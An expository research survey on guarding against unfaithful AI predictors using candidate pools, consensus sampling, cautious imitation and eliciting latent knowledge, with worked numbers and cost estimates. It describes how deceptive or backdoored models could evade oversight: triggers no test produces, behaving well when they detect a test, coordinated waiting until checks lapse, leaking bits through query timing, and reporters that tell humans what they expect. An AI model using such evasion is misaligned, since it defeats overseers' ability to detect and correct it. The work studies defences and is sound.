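That overestimate can leave the agent with no permitted action, in which case it has to stop or ask for help. The constraint also keeps it from taking good actions that no person would think of, which limits how far it can surpass the demonstrator. Nobody has yet tested the proposal, because computing the top set exactly is infeasible for models of this size. A small set of trained networks could approximate the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant hypothesis.

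## Using agreement when no true answer is available

All the methods so far need someone who can eventually settle a dispute between candidates. Sometimes nobody can, because even an expert can't recognise a bad output. Suppose the hospital asks a language model for a program that sends patient records to pharmacies. The program may pass every test and still contain a weakness that the model planted. An ordinary-looking picture can also carry a hidden message. Cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection of the output will reveal weaknesses or messages hidden in certain ways.

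The system can still compare the candidates and release only what several of them would have produced. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this with a guarantee. The guarantee relies on some candidates being safe, meaning they very rarely produce a harmful output for the given request. A safe candidate doesn't have to be faithful, since it may make any number of harmless mistakes.

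If two candidates each draw a random output and get the same one, the system can reasonably release it even if one candidate is malicious, because the other would have produced it anyway. Long outputs almost never match, but a language model can compute the probability that it would have written any given text, so the system can check how likely one candidate was to write what another wrote. Kalai (2025) points out in a talk that people can't do this, since nobody knows the probability that they would have drawn a particular picture of a cat.

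### Drawing an output and deciding whether to release it

The developer chooses the number of candidates k, the number s assumed to be safe, and the maximum number of rounds R. Nobody has to know which s candidates are the safe ones. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k candidates at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k candidates gives to that output.
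3. Release the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers, divided by the average of all k.

If R rounds pass without a release, the system abstains. The ratio in the last step is 1 when all candidates give the output the same probability, and close to 0 when only a few of them would have produced it.

Suppose the hospital has three language models that write a dosing instruction. Models A and B are safe, C is not, and the developer sets s to 2.

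| Instruction | A | B | C | Probability of being drawn | Probability of release if drawn | Probability of release per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 0.699 | 0.499 | 0.1 | 0.433 | 0.692 | 0.2995 |
| Half dose | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.563 | 0.15 |
| Ten times the dose | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.301 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

If the hospital picked a model at random, it would give the tenfold dose 30 percent of the time. With three rounds of consensus sampling, it would give that dose about 0.19 percent of the time and abstain about 17 percent of the time.

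With s = 1, the numerator of the ratio is the lowest probability that any candidate gives. The cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues uses the same minimum within its top set, and calls the demonstrator with the leftover probability. Here there is no demonstrator to call, so the leftover probability leads to another draw and finally to abstention.

### Why the risk is at most R times that of the safest candidates

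The proof takes a few lines. In one round, the system releases a particular output y with the probability of drawing it multiplied by the probability of accepting it:

(average of all k) × (average of the s lowest) / (average of all k) = average of the s lowest

The average of the s lowest probabilities can't be higher than the average for any other s candidates, including the s safest. Adding this up over all harmful outputs shows that the probability of releasing one of them in a given round is at most the average risk of the safest s candidates. There are at most R rounds, so

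P(harmful output) ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s candidates)

In the hospital, A and B each have a risk of 0.001, so the limit for three rounds is 0.3 percent, and the actual figure is 0.19 percent. The proof works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define harmful output or be able to recognise it. The proof assumes nothing about the other k − s candidates except that the system knows their true probabilities. The guarantee would not cover a candidate that could misreport its probabilities.

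The unsafe candidates can also convey little information through the system's answers. Kalai and colleagues show that the system behaves exactly as if it drew R outputs from the safe candidates and the unsafe ones affected only which of these it released, if any. That choice has R + 1 possible results, so it can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 4, an unsafe candidate can leak at most about 2.3 bits of a secret in each answer.

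These limits apply to a single request, so the risk adds up over many requests. If the safe candidates have a risk of one in a billion and R is 44, a system that answers 100,000 requests a day could average 1.6 harmful outputs a year and stay within the bound. The bound also helps little when the safe candidates aren't very safe. Kalai guesses that people can trick today's models into harmful answers perhaps 5 percent of the time, and a bound of ten times that rate would allow harmful answers half the time. He expects the method to be useful against planted weaknesses and hidden messages, which a well-behaved model should almost never produce by accident.

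Consensus sampling limits harm, but it does not identify the faithful model. The consensus rule with queries removes at least one wrong candidate with each dispute, but consensus sampling never removes C, which has as much influence on the thousandth request as on the first. An output that several candidates would have produced may also be false, because models often share errors. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer.

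### How often the system abstains

A system that always abstained would satisfy the risk bound, so the method also needs a limit on abstention. This limit depends on how much the safe candidates overlap. Their overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe candidate gives to each output. It ranges from 0, when no output is possible under every candidate, to 1, when the candidates are identical. For A and B, it is 0.499 + 0.3 + 0.001 = 0.8.

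If more than half of the candidates are safe, then

P(abstain) ≤ (1 − overlap/s)ᴿ

For example, if two of three candidates are safe, the unsafe one can give an output probability 0, but that affects only the lowest of the three probabilities. The second lowest is at least the lower of the two safe candidates' probabilities, so the average of the two lowest is at least half that value. Summing over all outputs shows that the system releases an output in each round with probability at least half the safe candidates' overlap. If the safe candidates are not a majority, the risk bound still holds, but the unsafe ones can force the system to abstain every time.

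With k = 3, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, each round fails with probability at most 0.9, so the system abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ. Getting this below 1 percent takes 44 rounds, and the risk bound is then 44 times the average risk of the safe candidates.

The actual increase in risk is smaller than a factor of R. If Z is the probability of a release in one round, the exact multiple is at most (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)/Z, which is always below 1/Z. An overlap of 0.2 makes Z at least 0.1, so the risk is less than ten times that of the safe candidates, however many rounds the system runs. A developer who doesn't know the overlap can't rely on this limit, but the factor of R holds for any overlap. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing outputs can improve on this trade-off. Any method that abstains less often must have a higher multiple in the worst case over which s candidates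 are safe.

### Two small experiments

The paper's synthetic test uses no language model, only three sources that each produce a string of 64 bits. One safe source tosses a fair coin for every bit, and the other makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source also tosses a fair coin, except at a few secret positions, where it always writes a fixed message. An output counts as harmful if those positions contain the message. The researchers tested messages of 1 to 16 bits over one to five rounds, with 20,000 trials for each combination.

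Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much more than short ones, as the theory predicts. A fair coin produces a given one-bit message half the time, so that output isn't evidence of anything, but it produces a given 16-bit message only once in 65,536 strings on average. The system abstained less often with more rounds. The two safe sources overlap by roughly 0.87, so by the formula above the system should abstain at most about 56 percent of the time with one round and 6 percent with five.

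The other test used Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available image-generation model. For each of 30 prompts, such as a lighthouse in a storm, two sources produced ordinary images. A third produced images that looked ordinary but contained an invented 20-digit card number, which a decoder recovered from all 150 of these images. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Method | Share of prompts with no image | Share with a hidden number |
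|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 0 (0 to 0.12) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.53) |
| Consensus, R = 1 | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.56) | 0 (0 to 0.12) |
| Consensus, R = 2 | 0.23 (0.10 to 0.42) | 0 (0 to 0.12) |
| Consensus, R = 3 | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.27) | 0 (0 to 0.12) |
| Consensus, R = 4 | 0 (0 to 0.12) | 0 (0 to 0.12) |

The 0.33 for plain mixing follows from the test's design, in which one source in three was unsafe. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check because the unsafe source was easy to detect. It gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to every other, while the ordinary sources had almost no chance of producing that image. The algorithm was therefore nearly certain to reject the image.

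The ordinary sources were also two sets of draws from the same model, so they overlapped completely. With complete overlap, each round should release an image half the time, so the system should abstain on 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 percent of prompts as R goes from 1 to 4. The observed rates are consistent with this. The test confirms that the calculation works with the probabilities of a real image model. It provides little evidence about an unsafe source that stays close to the ordinary ones, or about safe models from different developers.

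### Long outputs and low overlap

The method's main limitation is that separately trained language models may have almost no overlap on long texts, even if they differ only slightly in style. The two coin-tossing sources differ by only two percentage points per bit and have an overlap of 0.87 on 64 bits. Their overlap would fall to about 0.11 on 6,400 bits and to about four in ten million on 64,000 bits, the size of an 8,000-character text. If an unsafe third source did not support anything the other two produced, the method would then need more than 20 million rounds to bring abstention below 1 percent.

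Real text may be less extreme, because language models adapt to what they have already written. A model that tends to use one style of punctuation will usually continue in another if the text began that way, so the difference between models may matter only once. Still, in the 2023 work on copyright protection that inspired consensus sampling, even models trained by the same method overlapped little.

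Overlap is much higher when few answers are acceptable. Two careful models will often agree on whether a prescription is "safe" or "unsafe", and they may also agree on a chemical formula. But a discharge letter can be worded in millions of ways, so two good models are very unlikely to favour the same wordings.

Kalai and colleagues say the next research problem is to raise the overlap. Most of their suggestions involve a small, less capable model that is unlikely to hide anything. Large models could give it short hints and let it write the answer itself, check its answer at the end, or be trained to stay close to its style. They also suggest multiplying the probability of release by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1, which makes abstention much rarer but allows another L bits to leak. None of these suggestions has been tested in their work. Making candidates more alike could also give them the same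 faults, which matters because the guarantee depends on enough of them being safe.

### Giving an answer every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) objects that a system which often abstains isn't useful. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling (first appeared in December 2025), never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps every rejected output. If every round ends in rejection, it shortlists up to s rejected outputs, choosing those that had the highest probabilities of release. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the candidates gave it, then returns the output with the largest total.

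This adds a term to the risk bound:

P(harmful output) ≤ R × (average risk of the safe candidates) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

Here ρ is the probability that the final choice is harmful. The new term can be as large as 0.0097 when Z = 0.1 and R = 44, although Cui and colleagues argue that it becomes negligible as R grows. If the safe candidates have a risk of one in a billion, the original term is only 0.000000044, so the new term could be more than 200,000 times as large. When long outputs make Z tiny, the new term can be close to ρ.

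In the image test, for example, both rejected images would be on the shortlist after two rounds. The unsafe source gives its own image probability 1, so that image would have the largest total whenever it was on the list. By this calculation, the system would release a hidden number about 22 percent of the time with two rounds and about 4 percent with four. Ordinary consensus sampling would almost never release one and would abstain instead.

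The experiments by Cui and colleagues used output distributions from Qwen models as the safe candidates and altered versions of them to simulate unsafe ones. Their "safe rate" is the share of all requests that received an answer from a safe candidate, so abstentions lower it.

| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe candidate | Abstained | Answer from an unsafe candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
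| Unsafe minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe candidates collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe candidates collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the two figures that Cui and colleagues report. The new method has a much higher safe rate, and more of its answers come from safe candidates. But it gives about twice as many answers from unsafe candidates, because it answers requests on which the older method abstains. For a hospital that can wait, the gain isn't worth the added risk. However, an answer from an unsafe candidate isn't necessarily harmful, and the experiments didn't test the answers themselves.

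Another version of the system learns from feedback. If somebody later finds that an answer was harmful, the system handles similar requests without the candidate that gave that answer the highest probability. In simulations, about 90 percent of the candidates it excluded were unsafe. This version can discard candidates again, but only for harms that somebody eventually notices.

### Comparing candidates one token at a time

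In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on language models that they had fine-tuned to share a habit but have different faults. In one test, two models learned to end every answer with a joke. One also learned to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, even with up to 64 rounds for each. Neither model would have begun an answer with the other's word, so the two had almost no overlap, however similar the rest of their answers might have been.

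The choice of s also had a large effect. The researchers fine-tuned four models on medical questions, one with bad advice and three with good advice. With s = 1 and at most 20 rounds, consensus sampling answered 2 of 80 requests. With s = 3 it answered 78, and one of those answers was bad. The three good models had learned from the same data and differed only in their random seed, so their overlap was probably unusually high. If two of the four models had been bad, s = 3 would have been a mistake, because the safest three would have included a bad one and the bound would have included its risk.

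Their alternative compares the candidates at each step, when a language model produces a token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any candidate gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. A second rule starts from the model before fine-tuning and keeps only the changes that all the candidates share.

Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. One fine-tuned model gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gives 0.38, 0 and 0.62. The lower of the two fine-tuned values for each token is 0.38, 0 and 0, so the simplest rule always picks the first token. Under the second rule, the first token gets 0.38 because both models raised its probability. The other two keep their original 0.3 and 0.6 because one model raised each and the other lowered it. After rescaling, the probabilities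 are about 0.30, 0.23 and 0.47.

In the joke test, the simplest rule kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers and never produced either opening word. It did less well when five of six models had learned bad medical advice. It gave 22 bad answers out of 320, compared with 28 from a single model trained on all the data. The second rule gave 5, close to the original model's 3. Consensus sampling gave 2 but answered only 89 of the 320 requests.

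These rules answer more often than consensus sampling, but they lose its guarantee. Consensus sampling abstains with a probability equal to the share of probability on which the candidates don't overlap, while these rules redistribute that share at every token. If the candidates share only 0.38 of the probability at one step, rescaling can make a token about 2.6 times as likely as it is under the candidate that gives it the lowest probability. Over a long answer, such factors multiply, and no fixed number like R limits the product. The second rule also requires the original model to be safe.

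Narang and colleagues also tried requiring only three of the four models to agree. This recovered a joke that one model had never learned. The joke appeared in 104 of 128 answers, compared with none when all four had to agree. But in the medical test, 1 of 80 answers was bad with one badly trained model, 13 with two, and 36 with three.

All of these rules need the models' probabilities, which commercial services often reveal only for the most likely tokens. On GPT-3.5 and Kimi K2.6, the simplest rule often abstained because the two lists of revealed tokens had none in common. The rules also depend on the sources of training data being really separate. A single supplier who sold the developer data under three names could create agreement on anything it chose. Nobody has yet tested the rules against suppliers who know how the rules work.

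## How an unfaithful predictor can pass the tests

A developer who tests a single predictor has to find the question it gets wrong. The consensus rule makes this search unnecessary, because any harmful answer differs from the faithful candidate's and so triggers a query. But the rule fails if the faithful candidate leaves the pool or the person answering the queries is mistaken.

### Waiting for a condition that no test produces

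In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski calls an unfaithful predictor's change of behaviour after deployment a "treacherous turn". The change needs a trigger, and it is easy to write one that no test contains. A common example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors no one has announced. A program could answer correctly until its input contains those factors. The program can check for them with one multiplication, but a developer who wanted to set off the trigger in a test would first have to find them.

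In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy and Hubinger disagreed about how much testing can achieve. Kosoy argued that developers don't need to find astronomically rare failures. If a system will run for a year, running it for a year in each of 1,000 simulated worlds should reduce the probability of an undetected failure to roughly one in 1,000. Hubinger accepted that this might work for random failures. It doesn't work for a failure triggered by a condition, such as the appearance of the primes, because even a million simulated years in which the primes never appear give no information about what the system will do when they appear.

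The consensus rule catches both kinds without anyone having to guess the trigger in advance, because the faithful candidate still gives a different answer on the day the trigger appears. Cohen says that queries become infrequent but stay well timed. The operator sees nothing unusual until that day. With a single predictor, the operator would see nothing unusual even then, because there would be no second answer to compare. Training a second predictor helps only if it has not learned the same trigger.

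An unfaithful language model could pass a test by recognising it, without needing anything as unusual as a factored number. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported the same year that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a good safety score is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use, though neither finding shows that a model has a hidden plan.

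Kosoy proposed making training and deployment impossible to tell apart. The developer would train the predictor only on artificial worlds, where the true probabilities are known and caution can earn a reward. One reward that she sketched is

1 − (1 − a) × max [(p + b)/(q + b)]

Here p is the predicted probability of an outcome, q is its true probability, the maximum is over all outcomes, and a and b are small positive numbers. Declining to predict earns 0. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while giving "safe" a probability of 0.9 when its true probability is 0.05 earns about −13. A predictor trained this way should decline to predict unless it has good reason to be confident.

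Hubinger replied that a competitive system will need text from the internet, from which it could work out the year, whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, and how strong the controls on it are. Kosoy answered that her argument assumes the real world is like a random draw from the artificial ones. Hubinger agreed that this assumption was the difficulty and seriously doubted that it would hold in practice.

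### Errors that come together or one at a time

Suppose the pool has shrunk to the faithful predictor and 16 unfaithful ones, and the hospital can make only ten more calls. If all 16 give a harmful answer to the same prescription, one call removes them all. If each errs on a different prescription, ten calls remove ten of them and leave six. In Christiano's example, a pool needs a query for every candidate because the errors are spread out in this way. He and Cohen disagreed about whether real unfaithful candidates would err this way.

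Cohen thought the candidates had no reason to spread out their errors. A candidate that errs leaves the pool, so using up some of the budget helps only the candidates that remain. A candidate that pursues only its own goal therefore gains nothing by doing this. Cohen expected many candidates to choose the same few important moments to err, so that one query would remove many of them.

Christiano replied that a moment when a query is almost certain is a bad moment for a candidate to choose. He compared the candidates to firms that can sell in many countries. If they all crowd into the most attractive country, the profit there disappears and the others become better places to sell. With a budget of ten calls, the hospital must leave at least one of the eleven most dangerous prescriptions unchecked, and a competent candidate could aim for it. The hospital should then expect at least as much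 harm as the eleventh most dangerous prescription could cause. Christiano's own version of the argument had a billion queries and a billion candidates.

Cohen's solution is to have the candidates answer before the system decides whether to query. As long as the faithful candidate is among those consulted, a false answer triggers a check, so there is no unchecked moment in which to give one. An unfaithful candidate could then succeed only if others gave false answers anyway and the operators, after a very large number of queries, quietly loosened the rule.

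Cohen's argument holds if the operator, here the hospital, calls the pharmacist at every disagreement, however many there are, while Christiano's holds if it stops after ten. The operator would at least notice errors that come one at a time, since each call reveals another false answer. A long series of such calls is a sign that the pool contains many unfaithful candidates, so it is a bad reason to loosen the rule.

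The number of candidates could make this choice unavoidable. Christiano gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he would not be surprised if the shortest faithful program were 100 bits longer than the shortest effective unfaithful one. Adding useless bits to the unfaithful program could then produce around 2¹⁰⁰ unfaithful programs shorter than the faithful one.

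Cohen's best guess was that the faithful program is shorter, because an unfaithful program has to work out the truth to determine when to depart from it. The part that works out the truth should itself be a shorter, faithful program. Christiano objected that part of a program is not always shorter than the whole. A short program can generate and run a much longer one, which might be a description of a person. They did not settle the question.

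### Waiting until the faithful candidate is gone

Hubinger suggested that unfaithful candidates might coordinate by all copying the faithful candidate until the system stops consulting it, then all erring at once. Cohen doubted that they could keep this up. The candidates do not affect one another, each has one chance, and a candidate that errs early benefits as much from the others' waiting as one that waits. He compared them to people waiting for fruit to ripen on a public tree, where those who don't wait eat the fruit first. Hubinger answered that a large pool also contains programs that cooperate regardless of what decision theory recommends. Cohen thought such programs would need extra bits to describe and so would have little weight.

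Another participant suggested that the candidates' goals may partly overlap. A candidate might then prefer the success of a random unfaithful rival to a 99.9 percent chance that the operators end the experiment. Cohen expected few candidates to have this preference, since a world that suited one would probably contain little that another valued.

Coordinated waiting would be invisible to the operator, because the system makes no queries while the candidates agree. In a thought experiment from the same discussion, a machine has 10¹⁰ candidates of equal weight, and its demonstrator keeps a hammer to smash it if it misbehaves. Every candidate but the faithful one has a goal of its own and predicts that she will use the hammer. These candidates therefore recommend what she expects until she is distracted, and then they all recommend killing her.

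The result depends on α, which sets how many candidates the cautious imitator consults. With α at 10⁻⁴, the top set holds 10,000 of these equal candidates. If the system breaks ties at random, the faithful one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them, and the machine almost certainly kills the demonstrator. With α at 10⁻¹¹, the top set holds all 10¹⁰ candidates, so the faithful one can block the action and trigger a query. This is why Theorem 2 requires α to be below the faithful candidate's prior weight.

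If α is too high and the demonstrator is killed as a result, later data will not reveal the mistake. She does nothing when queried, so candidates that predicted she would do anything else lose weight. The record then best fits the explanation that she intended to get herself killed all along.

A candidate that cannot cause a catastrophe may still influence ordinary decisions. Suppose a full dose and a half dose are both acceptable. The faithful candidate gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while an unfaithful one gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The cautious imitator uses the lower probability for each dose, 0.7 and 0.01, and calls the pharmacist with the remaining probability of 0.29. When her answers are included, patients get the full dose about 90 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, though no single decision looks wrong.

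Each call provides on average 1.1 bits of evidence against this candidate, so the tests will soon rule it out, but a candidate with a smaller shift would take longer to rule out. When the target answers partly at random, Christiano expected the number of queries to grow with (ε/δ)² instead of ε/δ. With 16 unfaithful candidates for every faithful one, that means 256 queries instead of 16, before constant factors.

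Unfaithful candidates also influence when the calls occur. If 16 of them can each cause one call on a different day over 1,000 days, their choice of days could convey about 115 bits, enough for about 24 letters. Cohen argued in the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that a single well-timed call conveys little, and that any candidate outside the scheme could disrupt a joint message. He also suggested adding a one-in-a-million chance of a query at every step. Demski was not persuaded, and assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit the timing.

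### Losing the faithful candidate to a better guesser

The faithful candidate can also drop out of the pool even if its rivals haven't planned it. Demski gave an example in a reply to Cohen in the same discussion. A system is learning to imitate Sally, who has opinions about flowers, butter, salt and many other small things, and nobody could predict one of these opinions from another. The benign candidate, Ted, happens to be right about flowers, and the malign candidate, Jerry, happens to be right about butter. Butter then becomes important in Sally's life for a while, and Ted falls far behind Jerry before it has learned her views on butter.

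A few surprising answers can be enough to remove a predictor from the top set. Suppose Ted and Jerry start with equal weight, and on each of 12 questions about butter Jerry gives Sally's answer a probability of 0.9 while Ted gives it 0.5. Jerry's weight is then about 1,160 (1.8¹²) times Ted's, so Ted is no longer in the top set if α is 0.001. If questions about flowers had come up first, Jerry would have fallen behind instead.

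Cohen replied that gaps in knowledge should affect malign and benign candidates equally. For each malign candidate that knows about butter but not flowers, there should be a benign one with the same knowledge, so the relative weight of the two kinds is still what matters. This is a good answer for an exhaustive list of programs, but it is less reassuring for a pool of 100 trained networks, which will not contain every combination of knowledge and purpose.

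Demski argues more generally that Bayesian updating may never settle on one candidate when none of them is exactly right. Theorem 2 protects a candidate that gives the correct probabilities, but the pool may not contain one. Suppose the pharmacist chooses at random between the full dose and half the dose, with equal probability. The pool contains only A, which gives the full dose a probability of 3/4, and B, which gives it 1/4, so both are wrong by the same amount. Each full dose she chooses triples A's weight relative to B's, and each half dose divides it by three.

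With equal weights at the start and α at 0.001, one candidate leaves the top set as soon as one dose is ahead by seven. This takes 49 queries on average, and A and B are equally likely to leave. The other candidate is then alone in the top set, and its probabilities add up to 1, so the cautious imitator never queries again. The imitator learns only from queries, so the excluded candidate can never return. If A is benign and B is not, the hospital has an even chance of ending up with B alone. The operator would see only that the calls had stopped, which would also happen if A were left. Reducing α to one in a million delays the exclusion to 169 queries on average but does not prevent it.

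Several remedies exist in theory. SoerenMind, another commenter, suggested approximating the posterior over a single network's parameters and drawing a fresh sample of perhaps 100 hypotheses from it. A hypothesis would be excluded only if it gave the person's actual answer a probability of exactly 0. Each question that comes up would need at least one safe hypothesis in the sample, which is a much weaker requirement than having one hypothesis that is safe on every question. The method would still fail if all 100 hypotheses shared an error on a single question.

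Kosoy placed more hope in infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped develop in which a hypothesis can describe the parts of reality that are simple enough to model and leave the rest open. Such a candidate could describe Sally's views on flowers without predicting her views on butter, so it would not lose weight for bad predictions about butter. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether this would work. A system built from such candidates would presumably have to ask Sally about butter each time the subject came up, until one of the candidates covered it.

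### Questions whose answers nobody can check

Every method that relies on queries assumes that the answers are true. This holds if the target is the pharmacist's own judgement, because the right answer is whatever she says. But she may be wrong if the target is a fact about the world, and a wrong answer can remove the faithful candidate.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a problem of this kind using a hypothetical automated vault that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner picks actions whose predicted video looks good. Some of these plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

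The developer therefore trains a reporter, a second program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the training answers for scenes they understand. Training could produce a direct translator, which learns which parts of the internal state represent the diamond and reports what they contain. It could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person watching would believe. Both give the same answers on every scene that people judge correctly. When the diamond is gone but the video still shows it in place, the direct translator answers that it is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

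If both reporters are in a pool, they disagree about the swapped diamond, and the system asks a person. The person watches the video, sees a diamond, and answers that it is safe. The consensus rule then discards the translator, the faithful candidate.

Ordinary mistakes in the training answers have the same effect more slowly. Suppose people mislabel ten of 1,000 scenes, and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. The simulator copies the mistakes and the translator does not, so the labels favor the simulator by 66 bits, a likelihood ratio of about 10²⁰. Christiano and colleagues set such mistakes aside because the problem remains even with perfect labels.

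A more laborious query, such as sending somebody into the vault to look, might help, but Christiano and colleagues worry most about a system that could incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. They also considered having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. An observer might think of three flaws in the camera's software and miss the one the operator used, so a predictor that simulated that observer could give a wrong answer. But a simulator that checked for all 100 flaws a person could think of would match the operator's answers and still fail on a plan beyond human understanding.

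Another proposal was to penalise a reporter for being complicated, but for a large enough predictor this penalty favours the simulator over the translator. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which stays the same size as the predictor grows. A translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's way of describing the world and ours, but the dictionary grows as the two diverge, and eventually it is more complicated than the model of human reasoning.

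Another proposal is to test each reporter on many predictors. A translator depends on details of one predictor, such as whether two particular internal values are equal, so it produces gibberish when connected to a different one. A simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those the same way. The developer could therefore penalise a reporter for each predictor it works with.

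Christiano and colleagues answer this with a simulator that contains a description of the intended predictor. Before each answer, it spot-checks the predictor at random and gives nonsense if the predictor differs from the description. It therefore works with only one predictor and gets the best possible score on the penalty. The description makes the simulator longer, but perhaps not by much. A predictor that represents every atom in the vault may be enormous, but its description can be short because the same few physical laws apply to every atom.

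In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas, received 197 proposals, and paid out $274,000. *ELK prize results* describes two proposals that would also penalise a reporter if a small change could make it work with many predictors. A simulator can get around this penalty too if its code is so scrambled that adapting it is as hard as training a new one. Scrambling makes the simulator somewhat longer and slower, but it still has the advantage if the translator is much longer and slower.

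One group of proposals, close to the idea of a candidate pool, would give each reporter a random part of the predictor's internal state, in the hope that some parts would be enough for translation but not for simulation. Suppose translation needs 500 values, simulation needs 5 others, and each reporter receives each value with probability 0.99. A reporter receives all 500 with probability 0.0066. Of those reporters, 95 percent also receive the 5 needed for simulation. If each value is included with probability 0.8 instead, most reporters can't simulate, but the probability of receiving all 500 falls to about 10⁻⁴⁸.

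The first setting would still yield about three suitable reporters in 10,000, if training made honest use of what they saw. A system that abstained whenever the reporters disagreed could use the suitable ones without knowing which ones they were. But it would have to avoid asking a person to settle the disagreement, because the person would side with the simulators.

The counterexamples are weaker against penalties on computing time. A translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, while a simulator has to reason through the human's view separately. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of training questions hard enough that the translator would need less computing time than the simulator. They thought this was more plausible if the developer also checked each reporter's answers against one another. For example, given two nearly identical scenes, one with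 obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering, a simulator reports only the obvious tampering.

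## Counting the cost

A developer who keeps a pool of candidates has to find them, run every retained candidate on every question, and obtain the true answer when they disagree. For a pool of 100 leading language models, obtaining the true answers would cost the least and running the models would cost the most. Researchers disagree about whether unfaithful programs greatly outnumber faithful ones. If they do, no computer could run the pool.

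### Three costs

Let F be the cost of training one candidate, r the cost of one answer from one candidate, and q the cost of one query.

| Cost | With a pool of N | In terms of δ and ε |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | F × N | About T/δ steps, if a computer lists programs and runs each for T steps |
| Running them, per question | r × N at first | About r × ε/δ after queries have removed most mistaken candidates |
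| Queries, in total | At most q × (N − 1) under the consensus rule | About q × (log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ) under Kosoy's threshold rule |

The T/δ in the first row follows from the simplicity prior. A program with prior weight δ is about log₂(1/δ) bits long, and there are about 1/δ programs of that length.

Suppose the hospital handles 100,000 prescriptions and each candidate's answer costs one cent. A single candidate would cost $1,000 to run. The full pool of 1,024 would cost $1,024,000 if no candidate left, and the last 17 would cost $17,000. Queries would cost at most $20,460 under the consensus rule and $500 under the threshold rule. These limits don't depend on the number of prescriptions, but the cost of running the pool grows with each one. Candidates that never disagree stay in the pool, so the hospital may have to run several of them for as long as it uses the system.

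The pool may have to be larger when the target answers partly at random. The cautious imitator in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) can have up to 1/α candidates in its top set, and α has to be well below the faithful candidate's prior weight. If that weight is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, a single question could require running 100,000 candidates.

### A hundred frontier models

One of the pools Demski suggests comes from 100 separate training runs. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost about $490 million. A hundred such runs would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and cost about $49 billion. Newer models may well have cost more.

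Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to answering users. At Grok 4's cost per run, the whole $7 billion would have paid for 14 runs, and a hundred runs would have taken seven years of that budget. If each run independently has a 0.05 probability of producing a faithful predictor, the probability of getting at least one is 0.51 with 14 runs and 0.994 with a hundred. OpenAI's spending has grown a lot since 2024, but leading models have also become more expensive to train.

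Training 100 models instead of one would raise the total cost of development by less than a factor of 100, because most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final runs of released models. If the $5 billion total included one final run at $490 million, and the developer repeated only that run, the total would rise to about $53.5 billion, or about eleven times as much. But the experiments produce a single training recipe, so all 100 models would share any flaws in it.

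Running the models would cost more than training them. Putting every user's question to 100 models would have raised the annual cost of answering users from $2 billion to $200 billion, about four times the one-off cost of training all 100. The queries would cost almost nothing by comparison. If each question has one right answer, the consensus rule needs at most 99 queries to reduce 100 candidates to one. Even if each query occupied a team of experts for a week at $50,000, the total would be about $5 million, or 1 percent of the cost of training one model.

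A developer could instead divide the budget for one model among 100 smaller ones, giving each about $4.9 million and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold each year, so each candidate would get about as much as a leading model did three years earlier. The candidates would benefit from training methods developed since then, but they would still be much weaker than a competitor's single model.

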